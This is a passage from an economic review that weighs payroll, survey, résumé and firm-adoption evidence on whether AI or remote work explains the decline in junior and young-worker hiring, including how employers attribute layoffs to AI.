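| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | 2.3 |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | 6.9 |
| Relative decline of the young in exposed industries | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The bottom row is much the same in all three periods. Young workers in the same industries have had relative declines this large in ordinary downturns, so a decline of this size is not a distinctive sign of AI. This is probably the strongest result against using the size of the gap as evidence of its cause.

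Unlike the two earlier episodes, the recent period had no recession. Employment of older workers in exposed industries fell in both earlier episodes but seems to have risen slightly this time, although that estimate is imprecise. Meng and Chen also examined 30 periods without a recession, and the recent relative decline was larger than in almost all of them. So young people in exposed industries have had an experience typical of a recession while the economy kept growing. AI could explain this, but so could an interest-rate shock that reduced hiring without causing a recession.

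The result may also depend heavily on what has happened in a few large sectors. Meng and Chen randomly reassigned exposure scores among industries 999 times to see how often chance would produce a gap as large as the real one. It almost never did when they shuffled scores across the whole economy, but it did about 12% of the time when they shuffled scores only within broad sectors, so that one kind of financial firm could swap with another but not with a restaurant.

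### A smaller gap in national data

The payroll estimate comes from firms that use ADP, which are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the survey, and the margin of error for the survey estimate included zero.

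The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23.1 points at ADP firms and 21.3 in the survey. They disagree most about education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did 7.4 points worse than the least exposed at ADP firms but 24.5 points better in the survey. Changes the Census Bureau made to the survey's population weights may explain part of the disagreement. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without weights, the overall gap in the survey was 4.7 points.

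The decline in office-based industries therefore looks real, but the 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole country. Some of the missing workers may also have found similar jobs elsewhere. A young accountant whom a large firm didn't hire might have joined a new business with five employees, and the ADP sample contains few firms that small.

Meng and Chen found a similar weakness in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. The survey showed almost no relative decline among young workers in exposed occupations until mid-2025, then a decline of about 12% between July 2025 and September 2026. When they gave each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the later decline shrank to 2% and could easily have been due to chance. The survey also isn't strong evidence that there was no earlier decline. It interviews few young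 people in any one occupation, so through mid-2025 it could reliably have detected only a decline of around 11% or more.

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the whole labour market instead of beginners. Its first report, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change began before AI was widely used. NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reports that the researchers also looked for a falling share of workers in exposed jobs and a rising share of unemployed people from such jobs, but found neither. A 2026 update again found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

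This is good evidence against mass displacement, consistent with the payroll study, but it reveals little about young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Even if the 19% shortfall applied to the whole country and AI had caused all of it, the missing jobs would be only about 1% of total employment, which would be hard to see in figures for workers of all ages.

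## Remote work and AI in the same occupations

Americans worked from home on about 5% of workdays in 2019, more than 60% at the height of the pandemic and 25% in May 2026, according to the economist David Deming in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (2026). The shift to remote work began two years before ChatGPT, has outlasted the rise in interest rates and mostly affects the occupations that AI affects. Two teams have used almost the same regression to try to separate the effects of remote work from those of AI, and reached opposite conclusions.

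### Why each could reduce junior hiring

Firms often lose money on beginners at first and earn it back later. Suppose a beginner costs a firm $5,000 a year more than they produce during two years of training, then brings in $10,000 a year more than their pay for three years. The firm gains $20,000. If working from home makes supervision harder and learning slower, the yearly loss might rise to $8,000 and training might take three of the five years. The firm would then lose $4,000 and have no reason to hire the beginner.

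AI affects the same calculation in another way. Beginners offset part of the cost of their training by doing routine work, such as formatting slides or fixing simple bugs. If a language model can do that work cheaply, the firm's yearly loss during training might rise to $16,000, and it would lose $2,000 overall.

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) provides direct evidence for the remote-work mechanism. The study followed software engineers at a large online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Before the pandemic, engineers whose whole team sat in one building received 23.9% more comments on their code than engineers whose team was split between two buildings ten minutes apart. Most of that advantage disappeared when everyone worked remotely, and new and young engineers lost the most feedback.

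Code quality followed a similar pattern. After the firm called staff back for three days a week, engineers on teams based in one place became 1.4 percentage points less likely than those on scattered teams to write code that the firm had to withdraw immediately. That is a large difference, since only 3.5% of programs had such problems. The improvement was about twice as large for new engineers. But experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates, presumably because they spent more time helping those teammates.

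The retailer also hired a smaller share of young engineers while its offices were closed. Fewer than a third of its new engineers were under 29 during that period, compared with more than half before the offices closed and after they reopened. Generative AI can't explain this, because the share fell before ChatGPT was released and recovered while AI was spreading. A general slump in the industry is a less likely explanation too, because the firm kept hiring older engineers for teams spread across several places even after its offices reopened. However, this evidence comes from only one firm, with an unusually strict return-to-office policy.

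### Both causes in one regression

Lambert and Schindler looked for the same effect across the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from 2017 to 2025. The hiring records come from online résumés, mostly on LinkedIn. They counted a hire as junior if the data company Revelio Labs had placed the job in the lowest two of seven seniority levels, based on the job title and the person's work history. They counted an advertisement as open to beginners if the employer asked for no more than three years of experience.

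They measured an occupation's exposure to remote work by the share of its job advertisements in 2021–22 that offered at least some work from home. They measured exposure to AI with the same task-based score as the payroll study. The 0.77 correlation in the earlier worked example is between their rankings of 683 occupations on these two scores. Software developers were near the top of both rankings and electricians near the bottom.

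Used separately, the two scores predict almost the same decline in junior hiring. By 2025, the junior share of new hires had fallen by about 5 percentage points more in an occupation two standard deviations higher on either score, and the share of advertisements open to beginners had fallen by about 3 points more. For remote work, a difference of two standard deviations is roughly the gap between carpenters and financial analysts.

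When Lambert and Schindler included both scores in one regression comparing job groups within firms, the estimate for one standard deviation of remote-work exposure shrank only a little, from −1.88 points to −1.57. The estimate for AI exposure shrank from −1.59 to −0.45 and was no longer statistically significant. For job advertisements, the AI estimate changed sign. The correlation between the scores made the standard errors at most about 1.5 times as large, so lost precision doesn't explain why the AI estimate moved so close to zero.

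The remote-work estimate for new hires stayed negative and significant when any one of 18 broad occupational groups was excluded, including computing, where firms laid off many people from late 2022. It was also negative and significant in each of the four countries. The results for advertisements were less consistent, with no clear effect of remote work in the United Kingdom. Pay provides some further support. If beginners became less valuable to firms that work remotely, their starting pay should have fallen behind that of senior recruits. It did in occupations exposed to remote work, but not in those exposed to AI.

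However, these estimates compare occupations with one another. The junior share of hires fell to 8–11 points below its 2019 level in all four countries, and the regression can't identify a cause that reduced it for carpenters and financial analysts alike. Lambert and Schindler's September 2026 version is worded more carefully, calling remote work a predictor of the "relative decline" in junior hiring.

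### Whether measurement error could explain the result

Noise in the AI score could have caused effects of AI to be attributed to remote work. The remote-work score is the better measure because it records what employers offered, while the AI score relies on a language model's estimates of what AI could do.

Lambert and Schindler tested this with a simulation. They created data in which AI caused the whole decline and remote work caused none of it, then added random noise to the AI score. They repeated this 500 times at each noise level. For new hires, the analysis wrongly attributed the decline to remote work in 5% of runs only once the noise was as large as the real variation in AI exposure. For advertisements, the error rate never reached 5%.

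This is reassuring about a complete reversal of the verdict, but less so about a partial one. With noise that large, the wrong cause received more credit than the right one on average in the earlier worked example. Smaller amounts of noise would still shift some credit to the wrong cause, though less.

The simulation also assumes that the errors are random, but another of Lambert and Schindler's checks suggests that they aren't. This check used three AI scores to correct one another, on the assumption that errors specific to one score would not appear in the other two. Remote work remained a significant predictor in five of six cases. But the method also estimates each score's reliability, which should be between 0 and 1, and the estimates ranged from −11 to 5. The scores therefore seem to differ in what they measure, as well as in how noisily they measure it. If firms mostly use AI in jobs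 that the scores rank too low, none of these checks would reveal it.

They also ran four versions of the analysis with every combination of two remote-work scores and three AI scores. Remote work had the larger estimated effect in 22 of the 24 results. Both exceptions used a remote-work score that, like the AI scores, measures what people could do rather than what employers offered. This suggests that remote work's larger estimated effect could come partly from better measurement, but it was still larger in 10 of the 12 results with that score.

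### Firms that actually went remote

Lambert and Schindler then replaced the remote-work score with a measure of what firms did. They sorted each firm's job groups into a grid with five levels of remote-work exposure and five of AI exposure. Within each cell, they compared groups for which the firm had advertised any remote job in 2021–22 with groups for which it had advertised none. By 2023–25, the junior share of hires and the share of advertisements open to beginners had fallen 0.7 to 1.2 points more in the groups with remote advertisements.

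This is better evidence than an exposure score, because it compares firms whose jobs were about equally suited to both technologies. The estimate for advertisements is probably too high, since the two groups were already diverging before the pandemic. Firms also chose whether to offer remote work, and those that did may have differed in other ways, such as using more AI later. Matching firms on AI exposure doesn't rule this out, and Lambert and Schindler had no data on which firms used AI.

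Their results cover only the hiring of junior workers relative to senior ones, up to 2025, and they do not claim that AI has had no effect on jobs. They object to studies that rank occupations by AI exposure and ignore remote work, but they don't dispute studies that measure AI use more directly.

### Where the 64% comes from

The best-known estimate of remote work's share comes from Emanuel and colleagues, the economists who studied the retailer. They used a national survey to compare college graduates in jobs people can do from home with graduates in other jobs. In the remote-capable jobs, unemployment among graduates under 29 rose by 0.88 percentage points between 2017–19 and 2022–24, while it fell by 0.11 points among older graduates. After subtracting the change in the age gap in other jobs, they estimated that unemployment rose by an extra 0.65 points among young graduates in remote-capable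 jobs.

About 61% of young graduates are in remote-capable jobs, so an extra 0.65 points of unemployment among them adds about 0.4 points to the unemployment rate of all young graduates. This is equal to 64% of that rate's total rise of 0.63 points.

Remote work's share is very uncertain. Emanuel and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 for the 0.65-point estimate, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 1.23 points, so remote work's share could be anything from about 6% to about 120%.

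In this calculation, anything else that particularly hurt young graduates in these jobs also counts as an effect of remote work. The estimate persisted after an adjustment for AI exposure, but that adjustment has the same weaknesses as the one in Lambert and Schindler's work. Older graduates may also be a poor comparison group. If firms with remote teams hired experienced people instead of beginners, as the retailer did, remote work helped older graduates, and part of the 0.65 reflects their gain.

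One reader of Emanuel's summary for the New York Fed suggested that older people had moved into remote jobs because they liked them, leaving fewer for young people. An author replied that such moves between occupations are rare and that the share of the labour force in remote-capable occupations had barely changed.

The 64% applies to a rise of 0.63 points that ended in 2024. It may not apply to the two-point rise among recent graduates that the New York Fed reports up to March 2026. Emanuel and colleagues call for caution and expect that AI may matter more as it spreads.

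### The opposite result in payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that remote work explains little of the shortfall in their payroll data. When they adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's own remote-work score, the gap between young workers in the most and least AI-exposed occupations fell from 17.9 points to 15.2.

They also looked separately at jobs that people can't easily do from home. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in the more AI-exposed of these jobs, which include bank tellers, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists. Remote work alone can't easily explain this. But it doesn't prove that AI is responsible, since ordinary software was replacing clerks long before 2022. Some of these jobs can also be done partly from home, despite their classification.

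Brynjolfsson and colleagues then copied Lambert and Schindler's regression as closely as they could. The table shows the estimated change in the junior share of new hires, in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure. The résumé figures cover 2023–25 and come from the version of the analysis that compares occupations within states. The payroll figures compare 2025 with 2019.

| | Résumé data (Lambert and Schindler) | Payroll data (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) |
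|---|---|---|
| AI exposure alone | −1.34 | −1.06 |
| Remote-work exposure alone | −1.69 | −0.32 |
| AI exposure, with both included | −0.41 | −1.52 |
| Remote-work exposure, with both included | −1.42 | +0.59 |

In the payroll data, the AI estimate grows and the harm from remote work disappears when both the AI and remote-work scores are included. But with both included, the AI estimate was already −0.59 in 2018 relative to the 2019 baseline, so the junior share in exposed jobs was unusually high in 2019. Measured from 2018 instead, the AI estimate is close to zero for 2022 and −0.93 for 2025. That still favours AI over remote work, but the effect is about 40% smaller than with the 2019 baseline.

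### Why the two datasets may disagree

Lambert and Schindler found the same result in the United States alone, so the inclusion of other countries doesn't explain the disagreement. The samples also differ in the firms and workers they cover. The payroll data include few small or new firms. The résumé data cover those firms too, but only include people who post résumés, and those people choose what to list. If remote work mostly reduced junior hiring at newer firms, the payroll data would miss it.

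The two teams also define junior workers differently. Lambert and Schindler use job title and work history, while the Stanford replication uses age. Suppose a firm hires 100 people a year, including 40 new graduates aged 23. If it starts giving ten of the graduates' jobs to 25-year-olds with three years of experience, the junior share of hires could fall by 10 points under Lambert and Schindler's definition. It wouldn't change under the age definition if everyone up to 25 counts as young. If the firm instead gives those ten jobs to 35-year-olds who are changing careers, the junior share falls by 10 points under the age definition but might not change under Lambert and Schindler's.

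Remote work could easily cause the first kind of switch, since someone with three years of experience needs less supervision at home. A measure based on age would then miss part of remote work's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention the definition as a possible reason for the conflict, but attribute the conflict mainly to the samples. Researchers could check by applying both definitions to the same data. They could estimate age from the graduation year that résumés usually give.

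Until someone does this, neither result should count as refuting the other. Lambert and Schindler have more evidence on the mechanism and on what firms did. The Stanford team has records that don't depend on what workers choose to post, and it found a decline in jobs where remote work is a poor explanation.

### Remote work first, then AI

Deming thinks it is a mistake to ask whether remote work or AI is to blame, because they worked in sequence. In the Forked Lightning post, he describes an entry-level office job as a bundle of routine tasks and apprenticeship. Remote work weakened the apprenticeship by making it harder to learn from colleagues. It also let firms recruit experienced people who live far away, which reduced their need to train beginners. In 2019, fewer than 4% of workers lived more than 50 miles from their workplace, compared with more than 12% of recent hires.

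Remote work also changed routine tasks by turning instructions that people used to give across a desk into support tickets, shared documents and chat messages. Deming compares this to the shipping container, which put cargo into standard boxes that machines could handle. Once office work existed as digital records, firms could more easily hand parts of it to AI.

In the earlier example, a beginner was worth $20,000 to the firm. If remote work and AI each reduce that by $12,000, the firm would still hire after either change alone, but not after both. A theoretical model by Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo, which Deming cites, likewise implies that higher training costs and AI reinforce each other.

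The timing fits this sequence. The junior share of hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and only 5.4% of American firms had adopted AI by early 2024. Deming thinks May 2025, when Anthropic released the coding agent Claude Code, is a better starting date for AI's effects than November 2022.

Schubert (2025), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, provides evidence that remote work encouraged AI adoption. Firms that like new technology may adopt both, so a correlation between them would be weak evidence that one caused the other. Schubert therefore used an instrumental variable, a source of differences in remote work that should affect a firm's interest in AI only through remote work. He found that remote work greatly increased firms' demand for generative AI skills in their job advertisements. UCLA Anderson Review, a publication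 of Schubert's business school, adds that more of the AI tools are going into remote jobs.

This is better evidence for the order of events than for Deming's explanation of it. A firm that advertises for AI skills isn't necessarily replacing beginners with AI, and Schubert's result doesn't show that digital records were the cause. Deming's evidence on that point is mostly anecdotal, such as a 2020 letter in which JP Morgan told shareholders it planned to become "digital-first". Remote work also didn't create all digital records, since bank tellers' transactions were on computers decades earlier.

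Schubert also found an effect in the other direction, with firms more exposed to generative AI reducing their demand for remote workers after ChatGPT's release. Controlling for a firm's remote share in 2025 is therefore risky, because AI may already have changed that share. Lambert and Schindler avoided most of this problem by measuring remote work in 2021–22.

### What a sequence does to the question of blame

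If remote work led firms to use AI, then AI is a mediator of remote work's effect as well as a rival explanation. Suppose AI eliminates four junior jobs at a remote firm but only one at an otherwise identical firm where everyone works in the office. The two firms have the same AI exposure score, so a regression that adjusts for the score will attribute the three extra losses to remote work. This is correct in one sense, because those three jobs would have survived without remote work, but they would also have survived without AI.

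Bringing staff back to the office might restore the apprenticeship, but the digital records and the AI tools that use them would remain. Those three jobs would therefore probably not return, even if remote work contributed to their loss.

Even if remote work explains most of the decline up to 2024, then, it doesn't follow that AI will do little from now on. A forecaster who accepts the sequence should expect AI's effect to grow fastest in jobs that went remote first. (Deming doubts that it will stay confined to beginners, because AI that becomes good enough to do senior work will threaten senior jobs too.)

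### Observations that would separate the accounts

The three accounts predict different things about junior hiring:

| | Mainly remote work | Mainly AI | Remote work, then AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole teams return to the office | Recovers | Does not recover | Recovers partly |
| In-person jobs with high AI exposure | Little relative fall | Falls | Falls less than in remote jobs |
| Remote jobs with low AI exposure | Falls | Little relative fall | Falls less than where AI exposure is also high |
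| Remote work is steady while AI use grows | Levels off | Keeps falling | Keeps falling, mostly at remote firms |

The retailer's return to the office fits the first account, but economists would need the same evidence from many firms and would have to check that people worked side by side. The retailer's three-day rule brought engineers in for only 1.9 days a week on average, and Emanuel and colleagues found that adding one distant colleague to a team sharply reduced feedback among the others. Junior hiring might therefore not recover after a return-to-office order, even if remote work had caused the decline.

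The evidence on jobs exposed to only one of the two technologies is contradictory. According to the Forked Lightning post, the résumé data show junior hiring falling more in jobs like law, which are more exposed to remote work than to AI, than in jobs like reception work, which are more exposed to AI. The payroll data show young workers losing ground in jobs like reception work too.

New hires are a better guide to timing than total employment, because employment can keep falling for years after a single cut in hiring. In the payroll data, the AI estimate for new hires went from −0.85 in 2024 to −1.52 in 2025, when AI tools were improving quickly and remote work was no longer new. This fits a growing AI effect, but each estimate has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4, so the change could be due to chance. If the estimate keeps getting more negative through 2027 while remote work stays at the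 same level, remote work alone will be a poor explanation for the trend.

The sequence predicts that when two firms adopt the same AI tools, junior hiring will fall more at the one that went remote in 2020. Testing this requires data on which firms use AI, and exposure scores don't include that.

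## What firms that adopt AI do and say

Researchers can learn which firms use AI from surveys, software companies' records and job advertisements. They need these sources because exposure scores are only a rough guide to use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and found that exposure explains some, but far from all, of the variation in adoption between occupations. With adoption data, researchers can compare similar firms that do and don't use AI, instead of comparing different occupations, such as accountants and plumbers. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do might have changed differently even without it.

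One large study of this kind, from Denmark, found no effect of adoption on young workers. Another, from the United States, found that junior employment fell by about 9% at firms that adopted AI.

### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. They received about 25,000 responses in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and linked them to government records of each person's pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024. About 43% of employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, and about 6% banned them.

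Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who had neither used them nor been encouraged to. This looks like the premium Krueger found for computers, and it has the same weakness as the premium for pencils, since records show that these workers were already better paid before ChatGPT existed. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay since November 2022, they found no effect, and their confidence intervals rule out an average effect on pay or hours larger than 2%. An earlier version of the study gave a tighter bound of about 1%, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). Even people who used chatbots daily, or said they saved more than an hour a day, had no unusual change in pay. Most users said they spent the saved time on other tasks.

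Chatbot users became more likely to change occupation. Between November 2022 and December 2024, the time they worked in their latest occupation rose by about 4% of a full-time job more than it did for non-users. This shows that the method can detect a change when there is one. But chatbots may not have helped people switch, because someone in an unfamiliar job also has more reason to start using a chatbot.

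Early-career employment has fallen in several of these occupations in Denmark, as it has in the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Their estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of employment. Overall, that share fell by about 0.6 points from roughly 8%. If every encouraging workplace had the largest loss consistent with the estimates, the total would be 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points. By this calculation, AI explains at most a quarter of the decline.

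That calculation assumes that chatbots had no effect at the other 57% of workplaces, but people used them there too. About 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work where the employer offered no encouragement, software or training, compared with 76% where the employer only encouraged it. If the loss of early-career jobs is proportional to the share of staff who use chatbots, this 35-point difference could have caused a loss of up to 0.33 points without contradicting the estimates. Average use across all workplaces would be about 56%, which could have caused a loss of about 0.5 points, or most of the decline. This is a worst case, and the best estimate is close to zero. But the study is stronger evidence about the effect of encouraging chatbot use than about the effect of chatbots themselves.

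### American firms that recruit AI integrators

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used online résumés and job advertisements covering about 281,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had ever advertised for an "integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. They searched almost 199 million postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", then used a language model to classify the 603,000 matches. About 132,000 postings, from 10,433 firms, were classified as advertisements for integrators.

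Junior employment followed similar paths at firms that adopted AI and at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment kept growing. As in the payroll data, junior employment fell because hiring slowed; juniors at adopting firms became less likely to leave. The losses were concentrated in the jobs most exposed to AI.

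Adopters were unusual firms, however:

| | Adopters | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 546 | 108 |
| Share of firms in the information industry | 24% | 6% |
| Junior share of employees | 41% | 55% |
| Share of juniors in highly exposed jobs | 47% | 22% |

Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, which removes the effect of any shock that affected both groups equally. They also adjusted for industry-wide changes in each group. The estimate was again about 9%. They found no sign that juniors at adopting firms were unusually sensitive to changes in monetary policy.

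A shock that particularly hurt juniors at these firms could still explain the result. Remote work could be that shock, since Schubert found that it led firms to seek more AI skills. But if remote work were the main cause, junior employment at adopters should have started to fall behind in 2020 or 2021, and it didn't.

The timing is harder to explain, because junior employment began to fall before most adopters had advertised for an integrator. Only about 30 firms a month advertised for their first integrator before 2023, so fewer than 500 of the 10,433 adopters had done so when the fall began. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms reduced hiring because they expected AI to take over junior work. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors had tripled by the second quarter of 2023, which fits this explanation. Firms may also have used AI before advertising for anyone to integrate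 it, or the firms that later adopted AI may have been cutting junior hiring for another reason.

A second analysis aligned firms by the date of their first integrator advertisement. Junior employment at adopters did not diverge in the two years before that date, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after eight quarters. This is better evidence that adoption matters, because other shocks are unlikely to have coincided with each firm's adoption date. But the data end in March 2025, so the eight-quarter estimate can only come from firms that advertised by March 2023, a small minority of adopters.

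Even if AI caused the entire 9% loss, that would explain little of the national trend in junior jobs. Adopters had about 16% of the jobs in the data and a smaller share of the junior ones, so the loss comes to less than 1.5% of all junior jobs. AI could have had a larger effect only if it also reduced junior hiring at firms that never advertised for an integrator.

### Why the two studies disagree

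Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the Danish and American results. If Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots had lost 9% of their early-career workers, the early-career share would have fallen by about 0.7 percentage points, twice the largest fall consistent with the estimates. Timing doesn't explain much either, since the two datasets end only three months apart. Employment laws also don't explain much, because Danish firms can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American firms can.

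The definition of adoption probably matters more. About 43% of Danish workplaces encouraged chatbot use, which a firm can do with one e-mail. Only 3.7% of American firms recruited an integrator, which means paying someone to change how the firm works. However, Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect at workplaces that combined encouragement with training and a company chatbot, which weakens this explanation.

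The types of firm also differ. Many of the American adopters were technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic. In Denmark, firms' age, size, productivity and other recorded characteristics explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within an occupation. Differences between firms are therefore less likely to look like effects of AI in the Danish comparison, although it tests a weaker form of adoption. Economists could find out which difference matters by searching Danish job advertisements for integrators and linking the firms to the same government records.

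Employers can also respond to AI by changing what juniors do. At the American adopters, advertisements for junior jobs, but not senior ones, became less likely to list tasks that AI can do, though the evidence for this change was only borderline significant. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) studied American advertisements from 2021 to mid-2025, whether or not the firm had adopted AI. The average advertised job's exposure to AI fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, about 52% of the decline came from firms advertising different jobs, and about 39% from changes in the tasks listed for similar jobs. A study that counts only jobs would miss these changes in tasks.

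### The problem of choosing to adopt

Firms that buy AI may differ from others in ways that no dataset records, such as having more ambitious managers. According to *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), observational studies can't reliably separate a firm's choice to adopt AI from other economic shocks and from AI's direct effects. The paper instead uses a natural experiment, in which something outside a firm's control affected whether it adopted an AI coding assistant. Adopters are also a minority by some measures. Brookings notes that fewer than a fifth of American firms report using AI in any capacity. Results from today's adopters may not apply to firms that adopt it later.

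Adoption is also hard to measure. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) uses records of company ChatGPT workspaces, which leave out employees' personal accounts and any software that firms build on the same models. Hosseini and Lichtinger also miss "silent" adoption by employees. These omissions usually make an effect look too small. Suppose AI cuts junior employment by 10% wherever people use it, and half of the firms counted as non-adopters use it too. Junior employment then falls by 10% at adopters and by an average of 5% at the other firms, so a comparison finds an effect of 5%.

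Anticipation causes a similar error. If a firm stops hiring juniors because it expects AI to replace them, but hasn't bought any AI yet, researchers will count it as a non-adopter. Its hiring freeze is still an effect of AI, but the firm could reverse it if the technology disappoints, so a forecaster should not treat the missing jobs as work that AI already does. Some evidence suggests that anticipation has only a weak effect on hiring. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), employers who received information about automation in tax advice became 9.4 percentage points more likely to plan to adopt AI, from a base of 71%, but their job advertisements over the following months showed no effect.

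AI can also affect firms that don't use it. Imagine two advertising agencies with 20 juniors each. One adopts AI and takes clients from the other, which cuts its junior staff to 15. The adopter still has 20. A comparison would credit AI with adding five junior jobs, when it actually eliminated five. This is one possible reason to be cautious about a study, cited by Meng and Chen, that links adoption of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. (The assistant may also simply have made those engineers more useful.)

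Humlum and Vestergaard argue that spillovers in Denmark were small. Adopters should affect other employers mainly by changing their own hiring or pay, and they changed neither. The 11 exposed occupations' share of Denmark's total hours and earnings also stayed stable at about 20%. This is reassuring about the total number of jobs, but less so about beginners, who could have lost jobs while experienced workers gained them.

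### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Employers' own explanations for layoffs may show whether AI was the cause, since a manager who cuts jobs presumably knows why. The best-known American count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it counts the job cuts employers announce and groups them by the reason given. Employers attributed about 55,000 of the 1.2 million cuts announced in 2025 to AI, or less than 5%. David Deming writes in Forked Lightning that by May 2026, AI featured in 40% of accounts of layoffs.

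The two percentages may not measure the same thing, but employers are clearly mentioning AI more often. AI systems improved greatly over that period, so some of the increase may reflect more job cuts caused by AI. It could also reflect a few very large announcements, or a change in which explanations investors prefer. If a firm cuts 10,000 jobs because of falling sales, past over-hiring and AI, a count that records only the main reason will attribute all 10,000 to that reason.

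Announced cuts are also a small share of the roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals by American employers in a typical month. A count of layoffs also leaves out people whom firms never hired, and slower hiring accounts for most of the decline among young workers in both the payroll and résumé data.

Executives have good reasons to exaggerate AI's role. Brookings points out that people who regularly have to explain how they will use AI to save money have an incentive to give it too much credit for their decisions. It adds that a chief executive can take more pride in attributing layoffs to AI than in admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic. Some of the executives who predict large job losses also sell AI. Wang, Wei and Wang mention public warnings by leaders at Anthropic, Amazon and Ford, but caution that such accounts are not systematic evidence.

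Explanations for job cuts can vary even within one company. In June 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that AI would probably shrink the company's office workforce over the next few years. When Amazon announced 14,000 office job cuts that October, Jassy said that AI was not really the reason and that the company wanted fewer layers of management. Both statements could be true, but whether a count of AI layoffs includes those 14,000 jobs might depend on which statement it is based on.

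Employers also have reasons to understate AI's role. Saying that software has replaced people can anger customers and unions, attract politicians' attention and make the remaining staff reluctant to help introduce AI. A firm can call the same cuts "restructuring" without lying. It may also not recognise AI's influence, for example when a manager doesn't replace a departing junior because the rest of the team is keeping up. We don't know whether exaggeration or understatement is more common, so we can't correct the published counts by adjusting them in one direction.

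### What executives report in surveys

Executives have less reason to shape their answers for an audience when a survey is confidential. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years.

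These answers make it hard to believe that AI caused a large share of all layoffs, but AI could still be seriously affecting beginners. If a 0.7% fall in total employment came entirely from workers aged 22 to 25, who are less than a tenth of the ADP payroll sample, that group would lose at least 7% of its jobs.

Executives may also fail to notice small changes, and they have to imagine how many people they would employ without AI. Their forecasts describe plans, which they may change. Workers expect far worse than executives do: *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. This doesn't directly contradict a forecast of 0.7% lower employment, because someone else can fill a job that a person loses, but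 the gap is too wide for that to be the whole explanation. In Denmark, by contrast, 97.7% of chatbot users and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

### Requiring employers to state the cause

Some lawmakers want employers to say officially whether AI caused a layoff. New York State has asked for this in a limited way since March 2025, when it added a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation" to the notice that larger employers must file before a mass layoff. Hardly any employers ticked it in the first year, even as AI became a common explanation for layoffs in public announcements. The answers alone don't show whether AI caused few of those layoffs or firms were more careful on a government form than in front of investors.

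U.S. senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require major companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. It was still a proposal in May 2026, when the International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Jobs Panic Is Still Waiting on the Evidence* (2026) described it. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

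A legal duty to report AI-related layoffs would make employers' statements more consistent and give employers a reason to keep records, but it wouldn't show what would have happened without AI. An agency that replaces ten copywriters with AI can honestly report ten AI-related layoffs, even if it would otherwise have sent most of those jobs abroad. An honest report can show that AI contributed to a particular layoff, which is useful to the people who lost those jobs. Adding up such reports doesn't show how many more jobs there would be without AI.

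Employers could more reliably report facts that don't require them to judge causes, such as which AI systems they bought, when staff began using them and how many beginners they hired each quarter. Researchers could then compare firms before and after adoption, as Humlum and Vestergaard did, without guessing from job advertisements which firms had adopted AI. Chandar's *AI and Labor Markets* (2025) also calls for better data on firms' adoption. The Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, has asked the main federal statistical agencies to study AI's effect on work. Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports that the plan and two bills in Congress would coordinate this effort through an AI Workforce Research Hub.

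## From experiments on tasks to AI's share of economic growth

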